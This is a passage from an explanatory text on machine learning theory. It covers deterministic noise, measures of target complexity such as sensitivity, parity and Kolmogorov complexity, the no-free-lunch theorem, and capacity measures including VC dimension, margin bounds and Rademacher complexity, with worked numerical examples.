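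### Deterministic noise

Abu-Mostafa and colleagues call this unrepresentable part deterministic noise. If h* is the best function in the class, the deterministic noise at x is f(x) − h*(x), and its mean square is the approximation error. They use the term to explain how a learner can overfit data that contain no noise in the ordinary sense, as the degree-10 polynomial did on the degree-50 target.

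Lin, who co-wrote the book, gives an extreme case in the lecture slides *Hazard of Overfitting*. The target is sin(1126x) for x between 0 and 2π, and the model class contains only straight lines through the origin. The best line is essentially flat, so the entire target is deterministic noise. Its values at a few dozen random inputs would look like random numbers. Lin compares this to a pseudo-random number generator, whose output is completely determined but looks random.

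In the bin model, the part of the target that the model cannot represent adds to the approximation error and, when the inputs are random, also to the variance. Suppose there is only one bin, so the model predicts a constant, and the target is a line with slope 6. The best constant is the height of the line at its midpoint, and the approximation error, the line's average squared distance from that constant, is 3. If the 36 inputs are evenly spaced, the points above the midpoint balance the points below it, and the fitted constant varies only because of the random noise, with variance 1/36, or 0.03. If the inputs fall at random, the balance is imperfect, and a sample with too many inputs on the right gives a constant that is too high. Each output now differs from the best constant by random noise of variance 1 plus deterministic noise of variance 3, so the variance of the fit rises to 4/36,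 or 0.11. When a line was fitted to two points on a noiseless sine curve, all the variance came from deterministic noise.

Abu-Mostafa (2012) points out in *Overfitting* that deterministic noise depends on the class and has a fixed value at each input x. Measuring the output again at the same input would therefore help to average away random noise but not deterministic noise. Enlarging the class reduces deterministic noise but not random noise.

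The textbook has an exercise on what happens to overfitting when the target stays the same and the class gets smaller. The smaller class leaves out more of the target, so there is more deterministic noise, but it also has fewer coefficients to fit that noise with. In the degree-50 example, the smaller class does much better. A quadratic leaves out at least as much of the target as a degree-10 polynomial, but its three coefficients can't produce the huge swings that eleven can.

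### Data resources and target complexity

Abu-Mostafa concludes from the sine example that one should match model complexity to "the data resources, not to the target complexity". The textbook repeats this rule after the polynomial experiment, but refers to the "quantity and quality" of the data instead of resources. Georgia Tech lecture slides on the sine example give the same rule for any fixed amount of data.

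When data are scarce, the maxim is better advice than the popular formula. A modeller who matched the degree of the polynomial to the degree of the target would have had a true error of 9.00 instead of 0.127. The maxim is also easier to apply, because the modeller always knows n but usually doesn't know the complexity of the target.

Taken literally, though, the maxim is wrong about the bins. With 36,000 examples and a noise variance of 1 in both cases, the best model has 60 bins when the slope is 6 and 240 when it is 48. Using 60 bins on the steeper line would give an error of 0.055, more than five times the lowest possible. The slope also enters the formula with a higher power than n does.

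The textbook's wording partly allows for this, because "quality" could include deterministic noise as well as random noise. But deterministic noise depends on both the target and the model class. The same 15 points have a lot of it for a quadratic and none for a class that contains the target. If data quality includes deterministic noise, then matching the model to the data already involves the target, and the second half of the maxim no longer holds.

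How the best capacity changes as data accumulate also depends on the target. If a class with a fixed number of parameters contains the target, there is no reason to use a larger one. That is why the best degree levelled off as the training set grew in the experiment by Goodfellow and colleagues, which had a degree-5 target. If no class in the sequence contains the target, the best capacity keeps rising indefinitely. For example, no step function exactly matches a sloped line, so the best number of bins for fitting one keeps growing like n^(1/3).

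The best ratio of examples to parameters changes with the amount of data. For a slope of 6, the best bin model has 6 examples per bin when n is 36 and 600 when n is 36,000. Abu-Mostafa's lecture suggests, as a rule of thumb, having at least ten examples per unit of VC dimension, a measure of capacity that equals m for the bin model. This minimum is a little strict for the small sample, where three or four bins have a higher error than six. Aiming for exactly ten examples per bin in the large sample would mean using 3,600 bins, which would raise the error from 0.0025 to 0.1. The number of parameters may also be the wrong quantity to match to the data, because a penalty on large coefficients can make a high-degree polynomial usable with few data.

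The advice is easiest to defend when the modeller has already chosen a kind of model and must decide how large to make it. Even then, the best size depends on facts about the target that the modeller doesn't know. Balakrishnan derives a formula for the best window width when each prediction is the average of the examples within a sliding window, but warns that it is "not useful in practice" because it requires the target's maximum slope and, typically, an unknown noise variance. Modellers therefore have to estimate from the data which size predicts best.

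The form of the target can matter more than the amount of data when choosing the kind of model. A target with a slope of 48 needs four times as many bins as one with a slope of 6, but a straight line fitted to the same data has the same expected error, about 2σ²/n, for both slopes. The steeper line is therefore a more complex target for a model made of bins, but not for a straight-line model.

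## What makes a target relationship complex

A target can be complex for one model and simple for another, so it is unclear what "match the model to the complexity of the target" means. Researchers have not settled on a definition of complexity. *Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) lists half a dozen rival definitions of a simple function, including one whose boundary has few straight pieces, one that small models can learn, and one that a short program can compute. Paren expects these measures to agree on most functions, except for some carefully constructed ones that help to separate properties that usually occur together.

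### Degree, pieces and smoothness

The natural measure of complexity is the degree for polynomials and the number of segments for functions made of straight segments. A function can be simple by one measure but not by the other. For example, x² has degree 2, but no finite number of straight segments reproduces it, while |x| has only two segments but is not a polynomial.

The degree of the relationship also depends on how the input is recorded. If land costs the same per square metre everywhere, the price of a square plot is quadratic in its side length and linear in its area.

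Smoothness can refer to the number of derivatives a function has, which sets the best possible convergence rate, or to the size of those derivatives, like the slope L in the bin calculation. Lin's example, sin(1126x), has derivatives of every order, but its slope reaches 1,126 and it crosses zero more than 2,000 times between 0 and 2π.

### Relevant inputs and sensitivity

Another measure of complexity is the number of inputs that affect the target. A patient's record might have 20 entries, of which only two affect the outcome. A model that used only those two would need far fewer examples than one that used all 20.

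When the inputs are bits, a function is k-sparse if its output depends on at most k of them. *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (2022) also uses a finer measure, sensitivity. A function's sensitivity at a given input is the number of bits that would each change the output if flipped alone, and its average sensitivity is the mean over all inputs. A function that copies the first of n bits has an average sensitivity of 1. The parity function, which outputs 1 if the number of ones is odd, has the maximum sensitivity, n, at every input because every flip changes the output.

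Noise in the inputs can make the best predictor simpler than the rule that produced the data. Suppose the output is 1 only when two bits are both 1, all four combinations are equally common, and each recorded bit is independently wrong 30% of the time. Even when both recorded bits are 1, the chance that both true bits are 1 is only 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. The best guess is therefore always 0, even though the rule uses both bits.

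In *Trapped by simplicity*, Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect in transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models. They trained transformers on strings with randomly flipped bits, where a randomly chosen rule determined the correct output from a few of the original bits. The transformers came close to the best possible accuracy on new strings with the same kind of noise, but they typically failed to learn the rule itself, and their accuracy on clean strings suffered. The usual definition of true error assumes that new data come from the same source as the training data, so by that definition these models had hardly underfitted.

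### The shortest description

The most general measure is Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest computer program that outputs an object. For a function of 20 bits, the object is the list of the function's outputs for all 1,048,576 possible inputs in a fixed order.

Any function can be computed by a program that contains its whole list of outputs, and most functions have no program much shorter than that. Programs are strings of bits, and there are far fewer short strings than functions, so at most one function in about 500,000 has a program 20 or more bits shorter than its list.

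Kolmogorov complexity depends on the programming language, because a function that takes one word in one language may take a page in another. Switching languages changes a function's complexity by at most a constant, the length of a program that translates one language into the other. That constant is negligible for very long lists, but it can change which of two functions is more complex when both have short programs.

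No algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general. If one could, a short program could use it to find and print the first string with a complexity of at least a billion bits. But by definition, no program shorter than a billion bits can print that string. Compressing a string puts an upper limit on its complexity, but failing to compress it does not show that it is complex.

These measures rank the following functions of 20 bits differently:

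| Target | Relevant inputs | Average sensitivity | Shortest description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the first bit | 1 | 1 | A line of code |
| Parity of all 20 bits | 20 | 20 | A line of code |
| Random table on the first 10 bits | 10 | About 5 | About 1,000 bits |
| Random table on all 20 bits | 20 | About 10 | About 1,000,000 bits |

Parity is more sensitive than a completely random function, but its description is one of the shortest.

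Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) tested something close to the popular formula in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, using a compression-based estimate of Kolmogorov complexity. Their targets were functions of seven bits, which have 128 possible inputs. They trained learners on 100 of these inputs, without noise, and discarded any learned function whose complexity exceeded a set limit. When the limit was below the target's complexity, the learners typically couldn't fit the training data. Error on the remaining inputs was lowest when the limit equalled the target's complexity, as the formula predicts.

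But the experiment had no noise, and it measured the limit and the target on the same scale. Even then, the effect of setting the limit too high depended on the learner. A learner that chose at random among the functions that fitted the data got steadily worse as the limit rose, while the performance of a neural network with a strong bias toward simple functions hardly changed.

### Why parity is hard for some learners

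A one-nearest-neighbour model trained on the parity of every 20-bit string except one will predict the wrong parity for the missing string, whichever string that is. The 20 strings closest to the missing one each differ from it in a single bit, so they all have the opposite parity.

*Sensitivity as a Complexity Measure for Sequence Classification Tasks* (2021) explains that sums of simpler functions also fail to approximate parity if each term uses fewer than all of the bits. The such sum with the lowest squared error is a constant. An additive model avoids the curse of dimensionality when the target is additive, but it would learn nothing about parity.

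The problem is easy for a learner that knows the output is the parity of some unknown subset of the 20 input bits. Each example gives one equation modulo 2, with 20 unknowns that record which bits are in the subset. Thirty random examples identify the subset, out of more than a million possibilities, more than 99.9% of the time.

Solving the equations this way requires clean data, because a few wrong labels make the equations inconsistent. Peters and colleagues describe learning parity from noisy data as intractable.

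Neural networks also differ in how well they learn parity. Paren trained transformers and plain multilayer networks on strings whose label was the parity of about half the bits. The transformers handled noisy labels better but had difficulty with long strings, on which the plain networks kept improving as the data grew. The transformers had about 35 times as many parameters and used different training settings, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the architecture.

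### Equal capacity, different fit

A model class can fail on a target because it contains the wrong kind of function, even when its capacity is sufficient. In an example from Lin's *Nonlinear Transformation*, the inputs are points (x₁, x₂) in a square from −1 to 1 on each axis, and the target labels them by whether they fall inside or outside a circle of radius √0.6.

A linear classifier draws a straight line and gives each side a different label. If the points are spread evenly over the square, 47% of them lie inside the circle, so labelling every point "outside" gives an error rate of 47%. The best straight line only reduces this to about 39%. The remaining error is approximation error, which more data won't reduce.

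Replacing the inputs with their squares, z₁ = x₁² and z₂ = x₂², turns the boundary x₁² + x₂² = 0.6 into the straight line z₁ + z₂ = 0.6. The same type of classifier can then represent the target exactly.

Both classes have three coefficients and a VC dimension of 3, so their capacity is equal by either measure. Suppose instead that the target separates the right half of the square from the left. Ordinary lines now fit perfectly, but any classifier that uses only the squared coordinates has an error rate of 50%. The squared coordinates are the same for (x₁, x₂) and (−x₁, x₂), so the classifier gives both points the same label and gets exactly one of them wrong.

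One remedy is to use a class that contains both kinds of boundary. This increases estimation error because the class has more coefficients to fit: six for all quadratic boundaries in two inputs, and 1,326 for polynomials of degree 50. Another remedy is to look at the data, notice the circle and use only the squared inputs. Lin warns that this understates the model's capacity, because the modeller has already searched through many shapes by eye. A modeller could even write down the circle with its radius and fit nothing. That model would have no free coefficients, but the data would still have determined its form.

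### The no-free-lunch theorem

No learner can do well on every target. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, illustrate this with bowls of oatmeal. Each bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which gives eight kinds. Suppose a learner has tasted six kinds and must predict whether each of the other two is tasty. There are four possible cases, since each of the two bowls is either tasty or not. Whatever the learner predicts, it is right about both bowls in one case, right about only one bowl in two cases, and wrong about both in the remaining case. Every learner therefore has an average error rate of 50% over the four cases.

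Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, proved a general version of this result. If we count errors only on inputs outside the training set, then for any two learning algorithms there are, loosely speaking, as many targets on which the first does better as there are on which the second does.

The version in Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David's textbook *Understanding Machine Learning* counts errors on all inputs. Hirata (2025), in *No-free-lunch theorem for machine learning*, checked it by computer. Let the outputs be one of two labels, and let the training set size n be less than half the number of possible inputs. Then for every learning algorithm there is a data distribution with two properties:

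- Some function has zero true error on it.
- With probability at least 1/7, the algorithm learns a function whose true error is at least 1/8.

In the proof, we choose any 2n inputs, make them equally likely, and pick one of their 2^(2n) possible labelings at random as the target. A training set of n examples covers at most n of the inputs, so at least half remain unseen. Their labels are independent coin flips, so any prediction about them is wrong half the time. Averaged over targets and training sets, the true error is therefore at least 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4.

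An average can't exceed its largest value, so at least one target gives the algorithm an expected error of 1/4 or more. Let p be the probability that the error on this target is at least 1/8. No error rate exceeds 1, so the expected error is at most p + (1 − p)/8. Since the expected error is at least 1/4, p must be at least 1/7.

The condition on n is easy to meet. With 20 yes/no inputs, the theorem covers every training set of up to about 524,000 examples.

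The theorem applies to algorithms of any capacity, including those that choose their capacity from the data. It rules out a universal learner, and therefore any model selection rule that works for every target. But a target on which one learner fails need not be difficult for others. For example, a learner that always outputs that target, whatever the data, has zero error on it.

### Whether real targets are like random ones

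The theorem doesn't imply that all learners are equally good in practice. That would follow if every labelling of the inputs were equally likely to be the target, or under some other distributions with a similar symmetry. Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that treating all labellings as equally likely amounts to assuming that learning is impossible, because the next unseen label is a coin flip however many examples we have. They also note that methods such as least squares take both the data and a hypothesis class as inputs. Theory can then guarantee good performance relative to the class, but the modeller has to justify the choice of class.

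Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, agrees that the uniform distribution is only a mathematical tool. But Wolpert adds that showing that real targets are not uniformly distributed doesn't tell us which algorithm to use, because the true distribution could favour any of them.

In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) give evidence of how real targets differ from random ones by using trained neural networks to compress the labels of real data sets. For example, storing 10,000 yes/no labels directly takes 10,000 bits. If a classifier gets 95% of them right, we can store a list of its mistakes in about 2,900 bits. If the compressed classifier takes another 3,000 bits, we save about 4,100 bits, and fewer than one in 2^4,000 random labellings can be compressed that much. Goldblum and colleagues found large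 savings on most of the tables they tested and on standard image collections. They also rearranged tables of data, such as airline delays, into images, and networks designed for photographs still predicted well when trained on them.

This is strong evidence that the labels in those data sets are not random, and that one type of model can exploit their structure in quite different fields. It is weaker evidence about targets in general, because people usually collect data for prediction when they already expect the inputs to be informative.

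There is also a theoretical argument that useful targets have a structure that makes them easier to approximate. *Position: A Theory of Deep Learning Must Include Compositional Sparsity* (2025) starts from the result that any function a computer can calculate efficiently can be built from simple functions that each use only a few inputs. A deep network with the same structure can approximate it without the number of parameters growing exponentially with the number of inputs. Huang, Rosasco and Fiorito (2026), in *Learning Sparse Compositional Functions with Norm-Constrained Neural Networks*, extend this from approximation to learning, with bounds on the excess error that also avoid exponential dependence on the number of inputs.

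A network that computes the target may still be hard to find. Parity takes almost no computation, but Paren cites a proof that a broad family of learning methods needs exponentially many queries to find an unknown parity in the worst case.

### Structure or noise

Even if real targets are simpler than random functions, a modeller with one sample doesn't know how simple a particular target is. Reed and Marks (1999) illustrate this in *Neural Smithing*, a textbook on neural networks, with three fits to the same data, each a sum of evenly spaced bell-shaped curves. With 3 curves the fit is too simple, with 5 it looks reasonable, and with 30 it wiggles to follow the points. The 30-curve fit is overfitting if the data are noisy and the target is smooth, but the 5-curve fit is underfitting if the data are clean and the target wiggles. Reed and Marks conclude that "additional information is needed".

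The ten points from the quadratic example are ambiguous in the same way. The degree-9 polynomial through them has zero training error whether or not the outputs contain noise. It equals the target if the outputs are noise-free and the target is a polynomial of degree 9 or less, but it overfits badly if the outputs are a quadratic plus noise.

Reed and Marks also reject the rule of thumb that a simpler network is always better, because a larger network may come closer to the target and so predict better. But they warn that a very flexible network can fit the data in many ways and is unlikely to learn the right one without further constraints.

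Fleuret gives an example in which the best model setting for one target misses part of a more complex one. The training inputs are points in a square, labelled by whether they fall inside a disc, and a random 10% of the labels are flipped. A nearest-neighbour model that predicts the majority label of the 51 closest training points does best on a second sample from the same source, and its predictions are smooth. When Fleuret adds a second, smaller disc to the target, the small disc does not appear in the predictions made with 51 neighbours.

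If m of the 51 neighbours lie inside a disc, the expected number of votes for "inside" is 0.9m + 0.1(51 − m). This is a majority only when m is at least 26, so a disc with fewer than 26 training points usually disappears. Using fewer neighbours would recover such discs but let flipped labels cause more errors elsewhere, so a single setting for the whole square has to be a compromise.

Fleuret asks when structure should count as noise, since the odd labels around the small disc could easily be random. The answer depends on what we assume about the noise. Suppose the small disc contains ten training points and eight of them have the "inside" label. If each label is flipped independently with probability 0.1 and there is no disc, the chance that at least eight of these ten labels are flipped is about one in 2.7 million, so the disc is almost certainly real. But if mistakes come in clusters,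 for example because one person mislabelled a batch of similar items, the same ten points are only weak evidence of a disc.

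## How capacity is measured

Counting parameters is the crudest way to measure capacity. More exact measures are based on how far a fitted function's training error can be from its true error. This section considers labels with two possible values.

The training error of a function fixed in advance approaches its true error as n grows, but fitting favours functions whose training error happens to be low. Dive into Deep Learning uses memorisation as the extreme case. Each function in the class stores the labels of one possible training set and guesses on every other input. If we fix one of these functions before drawing a sample, its training error and true error will both be about 50%. But a learner that searches the class after seeing the sample will find the function that stores exactly that sample, which has zero training error and a true error of about 50%.

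Any one function in this class, if chosen before seeing the data, therefore has a training error close to its true error with high probability, yet the learner still fails. A useful guarantee must hold simultaneously for every function the learner might pick. This property is called uniform convergence, and it means that, with high probability, no function in the class has a training error more than g away from its true error.

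Uniform convergence is enough to make fitting work. Let ĥ be the function with the lowest training error and h* the function in the class with the lowest true error. Then

true error of ĥ ≤ training error of ĥ + g ≤ training error of h* + g ≤ true error of h* + 2g

The middle step holds because no function in the class has a lower training error than ĥ. The estimation error is therefore at most 2g, and the remaining problem is to find g.

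### Counting functions

Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average of independent outcomes can stray from its expected value. For one fixed function,

P(training error and true error differ by more than ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²)

With n = 10,000 and ε = 0.03, the right-hand side is about 3 in 100 million. Now suppose that the class contains N functions. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, a fact known as the union bound. So the probability that any function in the class has a gap above ε is at most 2N exp(−2nε²). If we set this equal to a small failure probability δ and solve for ε, we get the finite-class bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, every function in the class has a gap of at most

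√((ln N + ln(2/δ)) / 2n)

The parities of all subsets of 20 bits form a class of N = 2^20 functions, a little over a million. For 10,000 examples and 95% confidence, ln N is 13.9 and ln(2/δ) is 3.7, so the gap is at most √(17.6/20,000), or about 0.03. For a single function fixed in advance, the same formula gives 0.014. Searching through a million functions only about doubles the bound, because N enters through its logarithm. Squaring the number of functions, to 2^40, raises the bound only to 0.04.

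In *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, Zhao (2026) interprets the logarithm as the number of bits needed to specify a function. Specifying one of 2^20 functions takes 20 bits, far too few to store 10,000 arbitrary labels. If a function with such a short description fits the labels well, the fit is unlikely to be due to chance.

The bound improves when the learned function makes no training mistakes. A function with true error ε gets n examples in a row right with probability (1 − ε)^n, which is at most exp(−εn). The union bound then shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every function with zero training error has a true error of at most

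(ln N + ln(1/δ)) / n

For the parities, this is 0.0017 with 10,000 examples. With 30 examples it is 0.56, which is worthless, although 30 noiseless examples are almost always enough to identify a parity. The formula has to cover wrong functions whose error is only slightly above the limit, which are hard to rule out. If the inputs are uniformly random, the parities include no such functions, because every wrong parity errs on exactly half of the inputs.

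The union bound is also not useful for infinite classes. It adds up each classifier's probability of having a misleading training error, as if these events never overlapped. But two nearly identical lines mislabel nearly the same examples, so if one has a misleading training error, the other probably does too. Adding a separate term for each of infinitely many lines gives infinity.

*Understanding Machine Learning* gives a rough way to count the functions a model with real-valued parameters can represent. A computer stores each parameter with a fixed number of bits, usually 64 or fewer, so a model with p parameters can represent at most 2^(64p) functions. A linear classifier with 20 inputs has 21 coefficients, so it can represent at most 2^1,344 functions, and the finite-class bound with 10,000 examples is 0.22. Storing the coefficients with 32 bits would lower the bound to 0.15 but hardly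 change any prediction, so a better measure of capacity should depend only on the predictions.

### Shattering and the growth function

Even an infinite class can label n inputs in at most 2^n ways. The growth function G(n) is the largest number of labelings that the class can produce on any n inputs. For example, a threshold classifier on the number line labels every point below its threshold "yes" and every other point "no". There are infinitely many thresholds, but the labels of n points depend only on how many of the points are below the threshold. That number can be anything from 0 to n, so G(n) = n + 1.

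A class shatters a set of inputs if it can produce every possible labelling of them. The VC dimension, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, is the size of the largest set the class can shatter. If the class shatters sets of every size, its VC dimension is infinite. To show that the VC dimension is exactly three, we have to find one set of three inputs that the class shatters and prove that it shatters no set of four.

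Lines in the plane, with either label allowed on either side, have a VC dimension of three. They can produce all eight labellings of any three points that don't lie on one line. If all three labels are the same, a line that passes to one side of all the points works. Otherwise, one point has a different label from the other two, and a line can separate it from them.

No set of four points works, and there are two cases to check:

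- One point lies inside the triangle formed by the other three, or on its edge. Give that point one label and the three corners the other. Any line with all three corners on one side has the whole triangle on that side, including the fourth point, so no line produces this labelling. (Four points on a single line are the case where the triangle is flat.)
- The four points are the corners of a quadrilateral without dents. Give opposite corners the same label. A separating line would have one diagonal entirely on one side and the other diagonal entirely on the other side, but the diagonals cross.

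The same argument works in higher dimensions, because any d + 2 points in d dimensions can be divided into two groups whose convex hulls overlap. Linear classifiers with d inputs therefore have a VC dimension of d + 1.

Four points defeat lines only narrowly, since lines can produce 14 of the 16 labellings, but the shortfall grows very quickly. Sauer's lemma gives the general rule. If a class has VC dimension V, then

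G(n) ≤ C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, V)

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i things from n. For n ≥ V the sum is at most (en/V)^V, so the number of patterns grows like a power of n, not exponentially.

| Points n | Patterns from lines | Limit from Sauer's lemma | All patterns, 2^n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 4 | 14 | 15 | 16 |
| 10 | 92 | 176 | 1,024 |
| 100 | 9,902 | 166,751 | about 10^30 |

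To prove the lemma, we list the patterns that the class produces on n points and then delete the last point. Pairs of patterns that differed only on that point now coincide, so the number of original patterns is the number of distinct shortened patterns plus the number of these pairs. The shortened patterns come from n − 1 points and the same VC dimension, V. The pairs behave like a class with VC dimension V − 1 on n − 1 points. If they shattered V of those points, adding back the deleted point, which takes both labels in every pair, would give a shattered set of V + 1 points, more than a class with VC dimension V can shatter. Repeating this step gives counts that add up as in Pascal's triangle, and the sum of binomial coefficients follows.

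### The Vapnik-Chervonenkis bound

In *On the Uniform Convergence of Relative Frequencies of Events to Their Probabilities*, Vapnik and Chervonenkis (1971) studied when the observed frequencies of a whole collection of events approach their probabilities all together. The paper was not about learning machines, but the question applies to them. Each function available to a learner defines one event, "this function mislabels the example", whose frequency is the training error and whose probability is the true error. They had drafted the result by 1966 and announced it in 1968.

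They replaced the number of functions N with the growth function in four steps:

1. Bring in a second sample. Suppose some function has a training error more than ε away from its true error. Draw another n examples that the learner never uses. If n is at least 2/ε², that function's error on the second sample is within ε/2 of its true error at least half of the time, and then its errors on the two samples differ by more than ε/2. The probability of a bad gap is therefore at most twice the probability that some function's errors on the two samples differ by more than ε/2.
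2. Count patterns instead of functions. The errors on the two samples depend only on how a function labels those 2n examples. Functions that agree on all of them are interchangeable, so there are at most G(2n) cases.
3. Shuffle the examples. All 2n examples are independent draws from the same source, so it is pure chance which of them ended up in the first sample. Fix the examples and one pattern of mistakes, and deal the examples at random into two halves. The probability that the error rates of the halves differ by more than ε/2 is at most 2 exp(−ε²n/8).
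4. Apply the union bound to the G(2n) patterns, and double the result because of the first step.

The result is

P(some function has a gap above ε) ≤ 4 G(2n) exp(−ε²n/8)

The second sample is used only in the proof. It is needed because the true error depends on how a function behaves on every possible input, and over all those inputs an infinite class contains infinitely many different functions.

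Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and using Sauer's lemma gives the form that *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* uses. With probability at least 1 − δ, every function in the class has a gap of at most

√(8 (V ln(2en/V) + ln(4/δ)) / n)

For a linear classifier with 20 inputs, V is 21. With 10,000 examples and 95% confidence, V ln(2en/V) is 165 and ln(4/δ) is 4.4, so the bound is √(0.136), or 0.37. If the classifier mislabels 10% of the training examples, we can conclude only that its true error is below 47%, slightly better than a coin flip. Reducing the bound to 0.03 would take about 2.5 million examples.

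The real gap is much smaller than the bound. If the labels are coin flips, coded as +1 and −1, every classifier has a true error of 50%. When the 21 coefficients are fitted by least squares, the fitted value at a training point contains about p/n = 0.0021 of that point's own label, plus random scatter with a standard deviation of √(p/n) = 0.046. The fit therefore gets about 51.8% of the training labels right, so the gap is 0.018, about a twentieth of the bound. Searching for the line with the fewest training mistakes would produce a larger gap, but still well below 0.37.

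Some of this looseness comes from the proof. The bound is even weaker than the 0.22 we get by counting 64-bit numbers, and later arguments improved its constants. The rest comes from requiring the bound to hold for every data source and every function in the class.

### Finite VC dimension and learnability

A model class is learnable if some learning method can bring its estimation error below any chosen ε, with any chosen confidence, using a number of examples that doesn't depend on the data distribution. This requirement is strict because the same number of examples must be enough for every distribution.

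In 1989, Blumer, Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and Warmuth showed that, for two-valued labels, a class is learnable under this definition if and only if its VC dimension is finite. By the bound above, minimising the training error is then enough to learn the class.

The argument in the other direction reuses the no-free-lunch theorem. If a class shatters 2n inputs, it contains every labelling of them, including one that the theorem shows a given learner can't reliably learn from n examples. The learner can therefore fail even though the class contains a perfect function. A class with infinite VC dimension shatters 2n inputs for every n, so no number of examples is enough.

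*Understanding Machine Learning* also gives the number of examples needed. There are constants C₁ and C₂, the same for all classes, such that the required n lies between

C₁ (V + ln(1/δ)) / ε² and C₂ (V + ln(1/δ)) / ε²

Suppose the class shatters V inputs, and each input's label is decided by flipping its own slightly biased coin. The best function predicts the likelier side of each coin. Detecting a bias of size ε takes roughly 1/ε² flips, and the learner must do this separately for each of the V coins, which is where V/ε² comes from. When the class contains a function with no errors, the number of examples needed grows roughly as 1/ε instead of 1/ε².

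The lower limit means that better proofs can improve the constants in the VC bound but cannot remove the V or the 1/ε², because some data sources require on the order of V/ε² examples. A gap much smaller than the bound allows is evidence that the data source is easier to learn from than the worst one.

The equivalence has technical limits. Ben-David (2015), in *Notes on Classes with Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension 1*, constructs classes of VC dimension 1 for which minimising the training error fails badly. These classes are so irregular that some of the probabilities in the proof are undefined, which doesn't happen with the classes people use in practice. The theorem also doesn't extend to every kind of prediction problem. *Understanding Machine Learning* notes that in some more general settings, a class can be learnable without uniform convergence.

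### Why the number of parameters is not capacity

For many familiar classes, the VC dimension equals the number of parameters:

| Class | Parameters | VC dimension |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" below a threshold on the number line | 1 | 1 |
| "Yes" inside an interval | 2 | 2 |
| "Yes" inside a rectangle with sides parallel to the axes | 4 | 4 |
| Linear classifiers with d inputs | d + 1 | d + 1 |
| Sign of sin(ωx) | 1 | infinite |

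For any five points, there is a yes/no labelling that no axis-aligned rectangle can produce. One such labelling marks a leftmost, a rightmost, a highest and a lowest point "yes" and a remaining point "no". Any axis-aligned rectangle that contains the four extremes also contains the remaining point.

The sine wave in the last row has a single parameter, the frequency ω, and labels x by whether sin(ωx) is positive or negative. It shatters the points 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, however many we take. Let cᵢ be 0 if we want the point 1/2^i to be positive and 1 if we want it to be negative, and choose

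ω = π (1 + 2c₁ + 4c₂ + 8c₃ + …)

At the point 1/2^i, the terms after cᵢ contribute multiples of 2π, which don't affect the sine. The cᵢ term contributes either 0 or π, and π flips the sign. The remaining terms add up to something strictly between 0 and π, where the sine is positive, so the final sign is the one we wanted. For example, to make 1/2 positive, 1/4 negative and 1/8 positive, we set ω = 5π, and the three sines are 1, −0.71 and 0.92.

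The digits of ω store the labels, and a real number has unlimited digits. If a computer stores ω with 64 bits, the class has at most 2^64 functions, so its VC dimension is at most 64. The finite-class bound for 10,000 examples is then 0.05.

For neural networks, the parameter count is a better guide to VC dimension. Zhao proves a limit for networks whose units each output the sign of a weighted sum. Each unit is a linear classifier of the previous layer's outputs, and the network's growth function is at most the product of its units' growth functions, so a network with p parameters can label n inputs in at most (en)^p ways. Shattering the inputs requires all 2^n labelings, so 2^n ≤ (en)^p, and n is at most of order p log p. With 1,000 parameters, n can be at most about 15,400. The limit grows slightly faster than p, so it gives no useful guarantee for a network with far more parameters than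 training examples.

### Large margins and small weights

Under the VC dimension, a point counts as correctly labelled however close it is to the boundary. If we require every point to be well away from the boundary, a class of models can separate far fewer points, and this limit may no longer depend on the number of inputs.

Consider linear functions w·x, where the weight vector w has length at most B and the inputs have length at most r. Suppose such functions can produce every labelling of m points with a margin of γ, meaning that w·x is at least γ for every "yes" point and at most −γ for every "no" point. Write the labels as signs σᵢ = ±1. For each labelling there is then a w with σᵢ(w·xᵢ) ≥ γ for every i, and adding up these m inequalities gives

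mγ ≤ w·(Σ σᵢxᵢ) ≤ B × length of Σ σᵢxᵢ

This has to hold for every choice of signs, including the one that makes the sum shortest. If we choose the signs by coin flips, the cross terms in the squared length average to zero, so the average squared length is the sum of the squared lengths of the inputs, at most mr². Some choice of signs therefore gives a length of at most r√m. Then mγ ≤ Br√m, and so

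m ≤ (Br/γ)²

This bound does not depend on the number of input dimensions d. With B = r = 1 and a margin of 0.1, linear functions can separate at most 100 points in every possible way, whether there are 200 inputs or a million. Without the margin, linear classifiers with a million inputs can separate 1,000,001 points in every possible way.

The relevant quantity is B/γ, the ratio of the limit on the weights to the margin. A limit on the weights alone does not restrict a classifier that uses only the sign of w·x, because halving w leaves every label unchanged. But halving w also halves the margin, so for a given margin, a smaller weight vector separates the points more widely.

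The name for the largest number of points that a class can label in every way with margin γ is the fat-shattering dimension at scale γ. The full definition lets each point have its own threshold in place of zero. Peter Bartlett used it in 1998 to show that the size of a neural network's weights can matter more than the number of weights. In the version that Zhao states, every input value is at most b in size and the weights coming into each unit have absolute values that sum to at most A. The fat-shattering dimension of a network with L layers is then at most of order

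b² (cA)^(L(L+1)) log d / γ^(2L)

where c is a constant. The number of units appears nowhere, so a network can be as wide as we like without raising this limit. But the limit grows extremely fast with depth. If cA is 2 and there are five layers, the factor (cA)^(L(L+1)) is 2^30, about a billion. The theorem shows that small weights can keep capacity low in a network with many parameters. It doesn't provide a usable number for most networks.

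### Fitting random signs

The VC dimension considers the worst possible set of inputs. Rademacher complexity measures capacity on the inputs that the data source actually produces, by how well the class can fit pure noise. Draw n inputs, give each one a random sign σᵢ = ±1 by flipping a coin, and find the function in the class that agrees best with the signs. The Rademacher complexity is the average result over many repetitions:

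R = E[ max over h of (1/n) Σ σᵢ h(xᵢ) ]

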